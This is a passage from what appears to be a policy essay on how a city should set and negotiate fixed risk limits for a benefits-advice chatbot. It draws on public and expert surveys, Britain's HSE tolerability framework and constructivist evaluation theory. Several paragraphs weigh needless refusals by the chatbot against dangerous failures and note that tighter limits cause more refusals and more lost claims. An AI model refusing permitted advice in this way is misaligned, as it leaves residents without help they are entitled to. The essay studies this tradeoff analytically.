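Tightening the limit from 0.5% to 0.2% replaces B with C and raises the number of residents harmed from 75 to 100. If the parties think a dangerous failure is twice as bad as a claim lost after a refusal, C is slightly better, with a weighted harm of 110 against 115 for B. A regulator can't derive that weighting from the test results. Residents who have lost a claim and advisers who have seen the effects of a dangerous answer are better placed to discuss it.

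Adding a second limit, on needless refusals, can leave no version that passes. If the parties allow refusals in 10% of conversations and dangerous failures in 0.2%, C breaks the refusal limit, and A and B break the other one. The city could then restrict the chatbot to simple topics, reopen the advice desk or wait for a better version. The parties should choose between these in advance, because a city that has already closed the desk will be tempted to relax whichever limit is less embarrassing to relax. They should also check whether any version can meet a tighter limit before they adopt it. If none can, adopting it means switching the chatbot off, which they may have good reasons to do but should do knowingly.

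Requiring everyone's agreement to tighten a limit also lets the city block the change. The fixed limit still helps claimants, because failed talks leave them with 0.5% instead of no limit, but it may also become the strictest limit they can get. A rule based on HSE's test of what is reasonably practicable could require the city to adopt a tighter limit that claimants ask for unless it shows that the burden, including needless refusals, would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

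### How much AI risk the public accepts

Recent surveys suggest that many people want strict limits, at least on catastrophic risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

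The question about climate change comes close to testing whether people treat catastrophe as a fixed limit or as a penalty that benefits can outweigh. Half of them turned down a very large benefit, which suggests a limit, but they might have accepted a smaller risk or a larger benefit. Because the split was even, a regulator also can't use the result to find a number that most people would accept.

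In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. It isn't clear how this applies to the city's chatbot. If one conversation counts as one flight, a chatbot with 50,000 conversations a year would be allowed one dangerous failure every 600 years. Even C would miss that standard by a factor of 30,000, although very few of its failures would kill anyone. Respondents probably meant that AI should be checked as carefully as aircraft are, which is reasonable but doesn't set a threshold.

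Experts' estimates are also hard to compare with what the public will tolerate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if AI development carried on as usual. Their definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Someone refusing a 1% risk of catastrophe was probably imagining something worse, so the gap between the experts' estimates and what the Australians would accept may be smaller than it looks.

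The public's views on everyday AI systems only partly match the law. Lima and colleagues asked about 1,400 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States to judge four AI systems each, from a list of 48. On average, participants saw moderate risk in all 48 and wanted all of them regulated, but mostly opposed bans. They were more lenient than the EU AI Act about systems it prohibits and stricter about systems it leaves largely unregulated, such as software that summarises books. If parties could only tighten limits, they could act on the preference for stricter rules but not on the preference for more lenient ones.

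Lima and colleagues showed participants one-sentence descriptions of AI systems. For eight of the 13 rights and values in the study, participants didn't rate prohibited systems as significantly riskier than high-risk ones. The researchers suggest that people may not distinguish between levels of risk. Negotiators with time and evidence might distinguish between them more clearly, so a poll is a poor reason to loosen a limit and a poor substitute for negotiation.

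American voters seem to want binding rules of some kind. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This supports fixed limits, but a regulator would still have to decide how strict to make them.

### Who sets the limit, and who hears an appeal

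The combined position gives much power to whoever sets the limits, and few people want that to be the developer. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Letting companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements, and letting governments alone set them scored −0.42. The experts agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites another 2024 survey in which 51–78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

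Of six groups that might advise on thresholds, the experts gave the most support to academic and research institutions and the least to the public, with affected people in between. HSE took a different view in its nuclear document, which says that final judgments about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risks. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, so on HSE's principle both groups should have a say. Some developers don't appear to ask the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% because there was no evidence that it had consulted the public or sought regulators' guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

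HSE's structure suggests a way to involve affected people without letting them change the limit during an audit. In 1992 a separate Health and Safety Commission oversaw HSE. Its nine members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The law barred the Commission from telling HSE how to decide a particular enforcement or licensing case. Similarly, a national panel that included claimants could set the limit for benefits chatbots, and an independent auditor could apply it to each city.

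People also need a way to challenge a limit, and a public challenge can tighten it in one setting without reopening it for everyone. Barnes's inquiry proposed that nobody living near the new station should face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as the benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept its general public limit of 1 in 10,000 for industry as a whole.

Appeals should be able to loosen limits too. If the city's claimants believe that the 0.5% limit causes more residents to lose their benefits than it protects, they should be able to take the figures on refusals to the panel. The limit should stay in force until the panel decides, and the panel should publish its reasons. Critics may call a fixed limit paternalistic, and allowing appeals would answer them better than letting each city ignore the limit. Appeals would be slow, though, and some residents would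 lose out in the meantime.

An appeal can't help someone who objects to having a chatbot at all. HSE recognised that some people think certain hazards morally unacceptable, and it left Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks. Similarly, the elected city council should decide whether the chatbot is worth its risks before anyone discusses percentages.

### Does this break the rule against mixing paradigms?

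Guba and Lincoln warn against mixing scientific and constructivist assumptions, so they would probably object to the combined position. They want every conclusion to stay open to change, but the parties can't loosen a fixed limit.

But their own procedure already has limits that the circles didn't negotiate. The evaluator has to respect legal protections when she accesses records, and she can promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows. If claimants and managers agreed to publish everyone's case files, she would have to refuse. A legal limit on dangerous failures restricts the parties in much the same way, and they can obey it without holding any theory of reality.

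Treating the measured failure rate as a fact breaks Guba and Lincoln's rule, as it would for any negotiated threshold that a tester applies. The combined position depends on treating the rate this way, because parties who could negotiate the failure count after the test could loosen the limit without admitting it. Accepting the combined position means giving up this part of Guba and Lincoln's philosophy, but not their circles or their search for people the system has harmed.

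### Whether the limits leave anything to negotiate

Fixed limits can leave the parties with nothing to decide. With a limit of 1%, all three versions pass and the negotiated score determines the choice. At 0.2%, only C passes, so the parties' scores make no difference. At 0.05%, none passes.

HSE says that Britain's limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, a rate about 21 times lower than the limit. Most decisions therefore concerned which further precautions were worth their cost. People also demanded action on risks far below the limits. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which HSE would normally call broadly acceptable, but the public was concerned about landlords who put their tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

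AI limits may work differently because some are broad but vague. The AI Act's duty to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights could cover almost everything a claimant might raise. If a city treats all of that as settled by law, it can leave claimants only trivial details to discuss, such as the greeting. But the Act doesn't set numerical thresholds, and negotiators could help choose them, as long as a regulator checks that they haven't interpreted a right so narrowly that the limit no longer protects anyone.

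Research on environmental decisions suggests that it matters who draws this boundary. The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) found that participation improves decisions and their legitimacy when agencies do it well, but has "done more harm than good" when they do it badly (quoted in RCFP's *Research Council*, 2008). According to FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, the report also calls the power to define the questions critical and says that agencies must be committed to using what they learn.

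The city could meet that standard by publishing the fixed limits, the test results and the list of passing versions before negotiation begins. Claimants could then challenge a limit or ask why the supplier had offered only three versions. If only one version passes, the city should say so before asking 72 people to rank all three.
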